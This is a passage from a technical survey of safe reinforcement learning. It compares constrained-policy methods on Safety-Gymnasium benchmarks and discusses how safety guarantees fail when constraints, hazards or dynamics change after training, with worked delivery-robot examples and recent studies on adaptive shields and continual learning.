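The experiments compared twelve methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps each. The table gives average costs near the end of training for four methods on seven of the tasks, with returns in brackets. The cost limit is 25. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region so that, in theory, it contains only safe policies.

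| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (running) | 19.6 (3,056) | 18.0 (3,043) | 24.3 (3,134) | 24.5 (3,232) |
| Humanoid (running) | 18.3 (6,213) | 15.9 (5,451) | 25.5 (6,415) | 18.0 (6,497) |
| Hopper (running) | 28.1 (1,639) | 23.2 (1,597) | 22.6 (607) | 7.1 (1,692) |
| PointGoal | 26.9 (22.58) | 24.8 (19.34) | 22.0 (21.78) | 23.7 (23.79) |
| PointButton | 25.0 (7.02) | 28.9 (6.50) | 24.1 (9.05) | 24.4 (10.15) |
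| CarGoal | 27.4 (26.67) | 28.3 (23.07) | 26.8 (27.70) | 24.0 (27.11) |
| CarButton | 33.3 (0.85) | 34.8 (0.65) | 25.8 (0.52) | 23.4 (0.70) |

CPO and C-TRPO stayed well within the limit on the ant and humanoid tasks, but each exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks. One likely reason is that a running robot directly controls the speed that determines its cost, whereas a navigating robot incurs cost when it occasionally encounters objects whose positions change between episodes. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on three of these seven tasks, by less than 2 each time, and by 5.5 on a swimming task that is not in the table. CPO's deficit is much smaller here than in the 2019 comparison.

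The PID Lagrangian method ended close to the limit on PointGoal and CarGoal, but its return was only about a quarter of CSPO's. This was a poor result for a method that had damped oscillations well in Stooke and colleagues' experiments.

CSPO still violated its limit repeatedly during training. Each epoch was 20,000 steps. On PointGoal, CSPO recovered from a violation in 3.1 epochs on average, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian, and was over the limit in about 66 epochs, compared with 112. On PointButton, it recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian but was over the limit more often, in 104 epochs compared with 83.

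Belouadah and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for running and navigation tasks. The inventors of the winning method ran the comparison, as is usual in this field. Tuning can matter a lot. Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that extensive tuning improved several of the standard methods they used as baselines, for instance on the button tasks.

### Other results from 2026

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods on eight tasks, without a new algorithm of their own to promote. The methods included a fixed penalty, an exact penalty, standard and PID Lagrangian methods, and Sauté RL. Their benchmark trains agents up to 200 times faster than comparable older ones, which let them do ten runs of 500 million steps per task. No method was best across all tasks. They didn't include CPO, so their results don't show whether it works better than Lagrangian methods.

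Moghimi and Ávila Pires have no proof that their policies satisfy the constraint, yet these policies had higher returns than every competitor on all sixteen navigation tasks, with average costs under the limit. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) presents a method that does have a proof. On CarGoal and DoggoGoal, it violated the constraint in fewer than 0.5 percent of episodes, with returns close to the best of its competitors, which included CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. So having a proof doesn't hurt a method's results, but it is a poor predictor of how the method will rank.

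### Why the stronger theorem doesn't always help

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and infer that their tasks are harder than those in earlier tests. Lagrangian methods also use approximations, so approximation errors can't be the whole explanation. Another plausible reason is that CPO calculates its penalty from scratch at each update, whereas the penalty weight in Lagrangian methods accumulates past violations.

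Suppose the delivery robot's true cost is always 0.03 higher than predicted. At each update, CPO picks a policy with a predicted cost of 0.1, and the true cost is 0.13. A Lagrangian method raises its weight on the cost until the *measured* cost falls to 0.1, so it can correct a persistent error without identifying its cause.

Random estimation errors also matter. Ray and colleagues used 30 episodes per update for Point and Car, few enough that a policy that violates the constraint can appear to satisfy it by chance. CPO is more exposed to these errors because it acts on the latest batch alone, whereas a Lagrangian weight adds up estimates from many batches, so the errors partly cancel.

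A bad starting policy can cause problems even when every calculation is exact. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) studies cost limits of zero, where a randomly initialised policy is almost never feasible. When the policy is infeasible, CPO takes recovery steps that reduce cost as fast as possible and ignore reward.

Suppose the delivery robot can cross the wet patch slowly with no risk of slipping, and this is still quicker than the dry route. The best policy is then to take the short route and cross slowly. An untrained robot sometimes crosses quickly, so taking the short route more often would raise its cost. CPO never makes that change during recovery, and the robot increasingly takes the dry route before it has learned to cross slowly. In a toy problem with this structure, where the cautious branch earns nothing, Wagner and colleagues show that an agent initially taking the risky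 branch half the time can never earn more than half the best return.

Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction. This leaves room to learn the slow crossing. They prove that, with exact updates in finite problems, the policy converges to zero cost and the best return possible at that cost. They don't try to prevent violations during training, which they assume takes place in simulation.

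Researchers report different results for CPO with a cost limit of zero. Wagner and colleagues report that it often ends with low cost and poor reward, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that it kept reward high but remained unsafe, particularly with complex robots. The two groups used different tasks and settings, so CPO's behaviour may depend heavily on both.

Interior-point Policy Optimization also has trouble with an infeasible start. It adds a logarithmic penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit and is undefined beyond it, so the method needs to start from a feasible policy. In Belouadah and colleagues' comparison, it exceeded the limit on eight of the nine tasks.

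### What the scores leave out

All of these benchmarks calculate costs from the exact state of the simulation, so they never miss a collision or report a false one. Safety Gym also gives the agent a separate simulated lidar reading for each kind of object, so the agent doesn't have to tell a vase from a goal. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents on camera images instead, and concluded that learning safe policies this way "remains largely unsolved".

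The cost function covers only the harms that the designers included. The easier goal tasks have a vase in the scene, but hitting it incurs no cost, so a robot could knock it over in every episode and still get a perfect safety score.

When several harms count, the benchmarks usually add them into a single cost. Moghimi and Ávila Pires instead gave an agent separate budgets for entering danger zones, touching vases and setting vases in motion. With a budget of 15 for each, the agent earned a return of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5 on the harder version of CarGoal. Their agent with a single budget earned a return of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2.

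Most of the comparisons also measure safety by average cost. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained an agent on CarGoal with only a limit on average cost. It counts as safe by this measure, although its cost averaged 48 in the episodes that went over 25. Wagner and colleagues object to the use of a positive limit, which they argue suits battery use or wear but not catastrophic failures, because even one is unacceptable. A cost of 25 could mean 25 steps at the edge of a danger zone or 25 steps in contact with a moving object, and both count equally.

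Finally, Safety Gym draws its training and test layouts from the same distribution, so a good score shows that an agent can handle new arrangements of familiar objects. For example, the score of an agent trained on the goal tasks doesn't measure how it would respond to gremlins, which appear only in the button tasks.

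## Why must the constraint be specified before the guarantee can hold?

In every experiment so far, researchers fixed the cost function or safety rule before training began. The methods require this because each one computes a policy or a filter from the constraint. If the constraint changes later, the agent behaves as before until someone repeats part of that computation.

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) observe in *AnySafe* that most frameworks for safe control assume constraints that never change after deployment, which they consider too restrictive. In their example, a robot arm sweeping clutter from a table may first have to keep objects out of one region and later collect them there.

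### Where each method keeps the constraint

Methods that learn a policy spread the constraint over several learned parts. A cost critic $Q_c(s,a)$ predicts future cost under one particular cost function, and the policy then changes in response to the critic. In the method of Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, each update aims for the action probabilities

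$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\, Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

where $Q_r$ predicts future reward, $\lambda$ is the penalty weight and $\eta$ controls the size of the change. At the delivery robot's weight of 20, both routes score 2, so the update leaves the coin toss alone.

A neural network learns to reproduce the new probabilities, and the next update starts from those probabilities. After thousands of updates, the network's parameters reflect reward, cost and weight together, so an engineer can't find and edit a parameter for slips.

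In filters based on reachability, the rule enters through a margin $\ell(s)$, which is negative in unsafe states and positive elsewhere. The filter that Agrawal and colleagues build on learns a value $V$ that satisfies, for a system without randomness,

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Big\}$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. A negative value means that the system can no longer avoid failure. Because each state's value depends on the values of its successors, adding one unsafe region can change $V$ far away from it, wherever the system is moving too fast to avoid the region.

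The table shows what each method needs when someone adds a rule. "New trials" means running the agent again, in the real environment or in a simulator.

| Method | Where the constraint sits | What a new rule requires | New trials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Reward function, policy | A new penalty term and weight; retraining | Yes |
| Lagrangian | Penalty weight, cost critic, policy | A new critic and weight; retraining | Yes |
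| CPO | Cost critic, policy | A new critic; more updates, from a policy that may now be infeasible | Yes |
| Sauté RL | Remaining budget, policy | A second budget in the state; retraining | Yes |
| Lyapunov policy iteration | Baseline policy, allowance at each state | A baseline that satisfies the new rule; new allowances | Not if the dynamics are known |
| Shield | Automaton, winning region | A new automaton; solving the game again | Not if the model covers the hazard |
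| Barrier function | The function $h$ | A new $h$ that respects the limits of the motors | Not if the model covers the hazard |
| Reachable sets | Invariant safe set or value function | A new set or value function | Not if the model covers the hazard |
| Predictive filter | Limits in the search, backup controller's set | A new limit in the search; a new check of the backup set | Not if the model covers the hazard |

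### Four kinds of change

The mildest change is a new cost limit. If the delivery company lowers the limit from 0.1 slips per trip to 0.05, the critic's predictions are still correct, but the coin-toss policy now averages twice the permitted slips. The robot should take the short route on only a quarter of its trips. Keeping the old penalty weight of 20 doesn't produce this policy, because the same weight is correct for every limit between 0 and 0.2. If the company raises the limit instead, the old policy still meets it but earns less than it could. The shielded robot never slips, so it meets any limit.

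Yao and colleagues note that most methods fix the limit during training, although a self-driving car might need different limits on an empty highway and in a crowded city.

The second kind of change is a new rule about things the agent already observes. Suppose the robot has a map and a clock, and the company forbids it to pass the nursery door between eight and nine. The guarantees about slips still hold, but none covers the new rule. A shield's designer can add the rule and solve the game again with the existing model, but a robot that learned its policy from costs needs a new cost function and more training.

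Other hazards are missing from the agent's sensors or model. In Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank example, the rule uses three labels for the water level: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, and above 99. If the water can also become scalding, these labels can't express a rule against it, because scalding and lukewarm water at the same level have the same label. Until someone installs a thermometer and extends the model, the shield guarantees only the water level.

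In *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth similarly distinguish rule changes that use the existing vocabulary from those that need new features, objects or actions. They warn that even a correct edit may have no effect, or the wrong one, if the rule's terms don't correspond to anything the agent observes.

Some hazards are of a familiar type but out of view. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) states that a safety proof then requires the robot never to be in a state from which it can no longer avoid an obstacle it hasn't yet perceived. Whether this condition holds depends on the robot's speed and on the range and blind spots of its sensors. For example, a robot that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 1 m to stop from 1 m/s and 4 m from 2 m/s. With a sensor range of 2 m, it can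 meet the condition at the lower speed but not at the higher one, however good its filter is.

Finally, the dynamics can change while the rule stays the same. Sun, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* that a policy that met its constraint in training may violate it when the transition probabilities change, as the coin-toss policy does in the rain. They require the constraint to hold for every set of transition probabilities in a range chosen in advance. If the designer allows for slip probabilities of up to 0.3, the robot may take the short route on a third of its trips and earns 3.3 on average, down from 4. The guarantee then holds in rain, but not on ice that raises the slip probability to 0.4.

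The shield doesn't use the slip probability, so its guarantee holds in both cases. The guarantee fails if the dry route gets wet, because the abstraction assumes no slips there. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal make the same point in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) about reachability analysis, whose assurances often assume that neither the system nor its environment changes after deployment.

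A change can also make a rule stricter than necessary. If the wet patch dries up, the shield still blocks the short route, and the robot loses 4 per trip. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, says that fixed constraints are liable to become either unsafe or too conservative.

### The argument from a second cost function

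A short calculation shows how little a guarantee about one cost function implies about another. For a policy $\pi$, let

$$\rho^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

This is the share of the policy's discounted time spent taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the shares add up to 1. The expected total cost is then a weighted sum:

$$J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$$

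If we replace $c$ with another cost function $c'$, also between 0 and 1, the policy's new total is 0 when $c'$ is 0 everywhere the policy goes, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ when $c'$ is 1 everywhere it goes. At a discount factor of 0.99, the second total is 100. Both extremes are possible for any policy, whether or not it was feasible under $c$.

The upper extreme is possible even when harm is avoidable. The second cost function can be 1 only for the states and actions that this policy uses and 0 for all others, so a policy that takes a different route might incur no cost.

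A strict limit doesn't help either. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the cost function assigns 1 to each unsafe step, and the limit on the discounted total is 1. A feasible policy then spends at most 1 percent of its discounted time on unsafe steps. The cost function assigns 0 to the remaining steps, so if a new hazard does one unit of harm at each of them, the discounted total harm is at least 99.

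A guarantee carries over to a new harm when the old cost function bounds that harm. If the new cost $c'$ and the old cost $c$ satisfy $c' \le Kc$ everywhere for some constant $K$, the new total is at most $K$ times the old limit. For example, if the robot spills drinks only when it slips, and at most one per slip, then a limit of 0.1 slips per trip also limits spills to 0.1 per trip.

This bound loosens quickly when the new harm can also occur elsewhere. If $c' \le Kc + \varepsilon$, the bound grows by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount factor of 0.99, a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm at each step can add 0.1 to the total, which is the robot's entire limit.

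### A forklift on the dry route

Suppose the warehouse is reorganised and forklifts now cross the dry route, so the robot has a 0.3 probability of a collision each time it takes that route. Collisions affect neither its reward nor its cost function, which still counts only slips.

| Robot | Trips with a slip | Trips with a collision | Trips with harm | Recorded average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
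| Always takes the short route | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Tosses a coin | 10% | 15% | 25% | 0.1 |
| Shielded, always takes the dry route | 0% | 30% | 30% | 0 |

The shielded robot has the strongest guarantee but is harmed most often, because its shield sends it past the forklifts on every trip. The robot that always takes the short route is the only one over its limit, yet it has the fewest harmful trips. All three recorded costs are the same as before the forklifts arrived, so a monitor that checks them would not raise an alarm.

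The reversed ranking depends on the numbers. With a collision risk of 0.1, the shielded robot would suffer harm on 10 percent of trips, the coin-tossing robot on 15 percent and the third robot still on 20 percent. A constraint can make a new hazard worse when avoiding the old hazard pushes the agent toward the new one, but constraints don't generally have this effect.

Further training doesn't help while the cost function omits collisions. The two routes still score 2 each in the policy update, so the robot keeps choosing each one half the time. If collisions counted as much as slips, the dry route would score $2 - 20 \times 0.3 = -4$, and the robot would shift toward the short route. But a critic that learns from trials needs examples of the new cost, and 50 trips at even odds would include seven or eight collisions on average.

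Adding the hazard to the constraint may also leave no acceptable way to do the task. If the limit of 0.1 now applies to slips and collisions together, no mixture of the two routes satisfies it, since even the safer route causes harm on a fifth of trips, so the robot would have to decline some deliveries. If a declined delivery earns 0, the robot's best policy is to take the short route half the time and stay at its base the other half, which earns 3. A shield that forbids both kinds of harm would keep it at the base permanently.

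### Does the constraint have to be known during training?

An agent needs the constraint before it can learn a policy or cost critic that reflects it, but it can collect its data earlier. Miryoosefi and Jin (2021) separate these two steps in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent first explores without seeing any rewards or costs. It then receives them for the episodes it has recorded, and an algorithm computes a policy that is nearly optimal and nearly satisfies the constraints.

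For problems with finitely many states, their bound on the number of episodes is larger than the best existing bound by a factor of the episode length. For an eight-step delivery, this means up to eight times as many episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms.

This result weakens the claim that constraints must be known from the start of training, but it gives no protection during exploration, because an agent without the constraint has no incentive to avoid the stairwell. Someone must also assign costs to the recorded episodes afterward, which is impossible if the recordings don't show the hazard.

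For a filter that works at run time, the claim is too strong. A designer can add a shield after training, and so needs the rule only before the agent acts. Khandelwal and colleagues express the simplest version as a mask over a trained policy:

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi(a\mid s)\;\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is permitted in } s]$$

An edit to the list of permitted actions takes effect at the next step without changing the policy's parameters, though the policy may perform poorly if the edit forces it into situations that were rare in training. By contrast, Khandelwal and colleagues say that when a penalty weight changes, the agent may need some further training before its behaviour reliably reflects the new weight.

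The mask alone doesn't provide the hard guarantee of a classic shield, which also needs an invariant safe set for the new rule.

### When a rule arrives while the system is running

Even with a correct new filter, the system may already be in a state where it can't avoid violating the new constraint. The robot that brakes at no more than 0.5 m/s² and must stay 0.5 m from a wall can still stop exactly at the limit when it is 1.5 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s. If someone then raises the required distance to 1 m, the robot isn't yet violating the new rule, but it needs 1 m to stop and will end up 0.5 m inside the forbidden zone. To be safe under the new rule, it should have been moving at no more than 0.71 m/s when it was 1.5 m from the wall.

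*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) calls the largest invariant safe set within the permitted states the viability kernel. A new rule removes permitted states, so the kernel can shrink but never grow. It can also lose states that the rule doesn't forbid, such as the robot's position and speed in the braking example.

Derajić notes that enforcing the old safe set can't guarantee that the system will be inside the new one, so someone has to check this at each update or keep an extra margin. *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that protects a robot from vehicles that might emerge from blind spots, and recalculates where they could be as new observations arrive. Its theorem also has to assume that, after each recalculation, the robot's state lies in the new set of recoverable states.

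A robot must also be able to satisfy all its rules at once, not just each one separately. It may be able to avoid a wall ahead by braking and a forklift behind by keeping its speed, but it can't do both. Derajić makes this point about newly discovered obstacles, which a robot may be able to avoid only by hitting one it already knew about.

The kernel can become empty. The water tank's valve must hold each setting for three seconds. If the designer raises this to sixty, an open valve can let in 120 litres before it may close, but the tank holds only 100. The controller must open the valve at some point to keep the tank from running dry, so no starting level is safe against every possible flow, and no shield exists.

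The computation also takes seconds to minutes with the standard grid-based method, even for small problems, according to Derajić. A robot that keeps moving at 1 m/s during a ten-second computation travels 10 m without a valid safe set for the new rule. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) shortens the computation by starting from the previous solution and updating it mainly where the map has changed.

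*An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* also treats unexplored space as occupied until the robot observes that it is free. New observations then remove obstacles from the map instead of adding them, so the safe set doesn't shrink as the robot explores. This works only for hazards that a map of obstacles can represent, and only as long as nothing moves into space already marked as free.

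*Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments* (2020) deals with constraints that become known only during operation. It assumes there is a safe set in which these constraints will always hold. For a delivery robot, this could be a parking bay that it can always reach in time. The designer must identify the bay in advance and be right that no later rule or hazard will make stopping there unsafe.

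## What happens when conditions or hazards change after training?

A guarantee can stop applying when conditions change even if the agent causes no more harm than before, so only experiments can show how much safety the agent loses. Most experiments so far change the dynamics but keep the same cost function and test the agent on hazards it already encountered in training.

### New patients, same safety limits

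In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents to manage diabetes in simulation. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals. It observes glucose readings, the insulin still active in the body and recent meals, but not traits such as the patient's insulin sensitivity. For each combination of age group and treatment, the researchers trained eight algorithms on a single patient, then tested them on other patients without further training. The dynamics changed from patient to patient, but the safe glucose range stayed at 70 to 180 mg/dL.

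The table gives results for four of the algorithms. The risk index penalises dangerously low glucose more than high glucose, and lower is better.

| Algorithm | Time in safe range, training patient | Time in safe range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
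| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| Projection-based CPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The targets were more than 80 percent of the time in range and a risk index below 5. On average, seven of the eight algorithms (all but projection-based CPO) met both targets on the training patients, but none met either target on unseen patients.

The researchers trained on only one patient because real patient data are scarce, which makes this a harsh test. Training on fifty patients would probably produce a smaller gap. Still, the result shows that meeting a constraint in training is weak evidence of safety for a patient with a different metabolism.

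The researchers then added a safety filter without retraining the policies. It predicts the glucose curve for each of the policy's most likely recommendations and lowers the probability of those that would take glucose out of range. The predictor combines several learned patterns of glucose dynamics, with weights fitted to the patient's own recent data. For type 2 patients with an insulin pump, the filter raised CPO's time in range by 13.5 percentage points, to 95 percent. For type 1 patients, the gain was 4.7 points. For type 2 patients without a pump, PPO-Lagrangian's time in range rose by 4.5 points, but glucose also became more variable.

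A simpler filter with fixed rules often made things worse. It corrected high glucose with so much insulin that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, and glucose rose again.

The predictive filter acts against any recommendation that would take predicted glucose below 80, which is 10 above the clinical limit of 70. If the predictor overestimates glucose by more than 10 in at most 5 percent of cases, a recommendation that passes this check keeps glucose above 70 over the prediction period with a probability of at least 95 percent. This guarantee may not hold for a new patient, because the predictor may be less accurate for them. It also doesn't cover every decision the patient receives, because the filter makes risky actions less likely rather than forbidding them, and it switches off its predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80 to avoid overreacting to noise.

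### Adaptive shielding

A filter for robots in Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, also revises its model while the agent acts. The dynamics depend on quantities the agent can't observe, such as friction or mass. The filter predicts the next state as a weighted sum:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t)$$

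The functions $g_i$ are neural networks that the researchers train in advance and then keep fixed. The filter fits the weights $b_i$ to recent movements by least squares, which is fast enough to repeat during operation. The policy also takes these weights as input.

Suppose a robot loses speed in proportion to how hard it brakes, with a factor of 0.5 on a dry floor and 0.2 on a wet one. The first time it brakes on a wet floor, the filter still uses the dry-floor factor and predicts too short a stopping distance. After a few more stops there, the fitted factor moves toward 0.2 and the filter predicts longer stopping distances.

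To allow for such errors, the filter uses conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into a bound on the next one. With 99 past errors and a permitted failure rate $\delta$ of 2 percent, the bound $\Gamma$ is the 98th smallest error. If the order of the errors carries no information, the next error has at least a 98 percent chance of staying within $\Gamma$. A change of floor breaks this condition because the newest errors are larger than the old ones. The filter therefore uses an adaptive version, which adjusts the bound as errors arrive and aims to keep the long-run failure rate near 2 percent.

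At each step, the filter works as follows:

1. If the robot is far enough from every hazard, it carries out the policy's action without a check.
2. Otherwise, the filter samples several actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each.
3. It gives each action the score $\nu - 2L\Gamma$, where $\nu$ is the predicted clearance from the hazard and $L$ limits how fast the clearance can change with position. The factor of 2 allows for errors about both the robot and its surroundings.
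4. It picks at random among the best actions with positive scores. If no score is positive, it takes the action with the highest one.

With $L = 1$, a predicted clearance of 0.25 m and an error bound of 0.1 m give a score of 0.05, so the action passes. If the bound rises to 0.15 m on a slippery floor, the score drops to −0.05 and the same action fails.

The theorem limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to

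$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ accounts for steps at which the filter has no safe action to choose. If it always has one, at most 2 percent of steps are unsafe on average, or 20 in every 1,000. If $\bar\epsilon$ is 0.05, the limit is 6.9 percent. The theorem puts no ceiling on $\bar\epsilon$ except 1, at which every step may be unsafe. So despite checking single actions, this shield has only an expected-cost guarantee, and a much weaker one than a classic shield with a correct model.

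The researchers tested the shield on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction varied between 0.3 and 1.7 in training, and from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5 in testing. The tests also had more obstacles, but the cost function and the kinds of hazard stayed the same. Combined with a training term that steers the policy away from costly actions, the shield had one of the best trade-offs between reward and violations on every task. CPO and Sauté RL also had low costs but earned less reward. The competitors had one advantage, because they received the true values of the hidden quantities, while the shielded agent had to infer them.

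This performance depends on data from 1,000 earlier episodes of an ordinary PPO agent, which the researchers used to train the functions $g_i$. The theorem doesn't cover any harm done while collecting that data.

### Forecasting the constraint

A filter that learns from errors reacts after conditions change. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (May 2026), Tomashevskiy tries to tighten constraints before the change. In the study, a simulated car merges onto a highway while traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise change. The hazard is still a collision, but the method adjusts the required gaps and closing speeds to the traffic it predicts.

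The method also divides a budget for total cost across the remaining steps. If the car has a budget of 2 left for 100 steps, each step may cost at most 0.02. The method lowers this limit when it forecasts riskier traffic or conditions that change faster than the car can adapt. It estimates the car's capacity to adapt from the largest recent change that the car handled without using an emergency fallback.

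An agent without constraints averaged 165 violations and a reward of 178. Fixed constraints cut violations by 97 percent, to 4.8, with an average reward of 119. The adaptive method cut them by a further two-thirds, to 1.6, with an average reward of 110. However, the adaptive method received the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, and a real car would have to infer them.

Tomashevskiy's later study, from September 2026, removes this advantage. The car infers the conditions from the first moments of each episode, forecasts how they will develop over at least ten steps, and uses conformal prediction to allow for errors in the forecast. It accepts only manoeuvres that keep a safe clearance across the whole range of forecast conditions. The forecasts depend on conditions following a learnable pattern.

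With conditions that never changed, this filter reduced the collision rate of one learning algorithm from 5.6 to 0.2 percent. When conditions had an even chance of changing after each episode, the rate fell from 19.1 to about 1 percent. A large part of the benefit therefore has nothing to do with change. A comparison of partial versions, with a 30 percent chance of change after each episode, is more informative:

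| Version | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| No safety filter | 17.5% |
| Fixed constraint | 6.7% |
| Constraint adapted to current conditions | 2.7% |
| Constraint adapted to forecast conditions | 2.0% |
| Forecast with allowance for errors | 0.2% |

Forecasting by itself helped only a little. The largest relative improvement, a factor of ten, came from allowing for errors in the forecast.

Tomashevskiy also tested the filter on three other road layouts. The collision rate fell from 6.2 to 0.5 percent at an intersection and from 7.9 to 0.4 percent on a racetrack. The published figures for the highway and merging layouts appear to have been swapped, since the detailed merging results average to the numbers in the highway row. If so, the highway rate fell from 14.8 to 1.9 percent, the smallest relative reduction of the four. Neither driving study compared its method with CPO or a Lagrangian method.

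### Agents that keep learning

An agent can also adapt by continuing to train, but it may then lose skills it had before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is the study of how to prevent this, and work on combining continual learning with safety is recent. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) notes that an early method for safe lifelong learning ignored forgetting.

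*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) introduces three benchmarks for changing conditions. In two of them, a simulated cheetah or ant has to run without exceeding a speed limit, and every million steps it loses legs or gets them back. In the third, a robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence, with a coffee mug in its way. The constraint there is on the mug's tilt, measured in degrees. The dynamics change in the first two benchmarks and the task changes in the third, but each benchmark's safety constraint stays the same.

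The next table gives averages over five runs. Forgetting is the reward an agent loses between leaving a task and returning to it, as a share of its reward range.

| Method | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: total cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 55,758 |
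| PID Lagrangian | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

Safe EWC is one of the two methods that Coursey and colleagues propose. It subtracts a fixed penalty for costs from the reward and adds elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

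Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of a parameter after the old task, and $F_i$ estimates how strongly that parameter affected the old policy's choices.

Safe EWC had the lowest cost with the cheetah and the ant, but it rarely completed the arm's tasks. The penalty weight of 5 may explain this, as fixed penalties are known to be hard to choose. A speeding cheetah loses 5 points per step, whereas an arm that has knocked the mug flat loses 450.

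CPO's costs spiked when the arm's task switched from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safe behaviour when the reward changes. The second spike is better evidence for this than the first, because at the first switch the arm had not yet learned to reach for the button without touching the mug.

Their other method gives less protection to parameters associated with costly behaviour, so that the agent can unlearn it. With the cheetah, this method's total cost was 6,294, hardly better than with no constraint. Evidently, letting the agent unlearn unsafe behaviour didn't stop it from learning new unsafe behaviour. The researchers also assumed that the agent knows when a task changes, which made the problem easier for all the methods than it would be for a deployed robot.

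### Certified updates

Retraining can erase safe behaviour because a neural network uses the same parameters in every state. An update that makes the agent more likely to turn right in a new building can have the same effect in the old one, where turning right leads to a stairwell. If the new training data contain no examples from the old building, the training objective does not penalise this change. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds such a penalty, but a large enough reward can outweigh it.

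In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) showed that retraining can make agents forget how to avoid earlier hazards. They used Frozen Lake, a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. They trained agents on one map, then retrained them on another with the holes in different places. After ordinary retraining, the agents still chose safely in 88 percent of the old map's critical states, those where at least one action is unsafe. Yet only one in ten avoided the holes when crossing the old map, because a single wrong choice on the usual path is enough to fall in. The agents forgot even though their input identified the map. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), six in ten avoided the holes.

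Their method, SafeAdapt, replaces the penalty with a hard limit on the parameters:

1. An engineer supplies a rule that labels every unsafe combination of state and action in the old task.
2. A program computes a range around each parameter, as wide as possible, such that every network within these ranges acts safely in every critical state. To check this, it passes whole ranges of parameter values through the network and obtains bounds on the outputs.
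3. The agent trains on the new task. After each update, the program moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest end.

If a parameter starts at 0.7 and may move by 0.2, for instance, an update to 0.95 becomes 0.9.

If a critical state has at most $M$ safe actions, the check requires their total probability to exceed $M/(1+M)$. With three safe actions, the total must be above 3/4, so the most likely safe action has a probability above 1/4, and every unsafe action has a probability below 1/4. An agent that always takes its most likely action therefore takes a safe one.

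With SafeAdapt, all ten agents avoided the old holes and reached the new goal, and nine could still reach the old goal. On larger maps, agents remained perfectly safe on the old task but performed modestly worse on the new task at the largest size.

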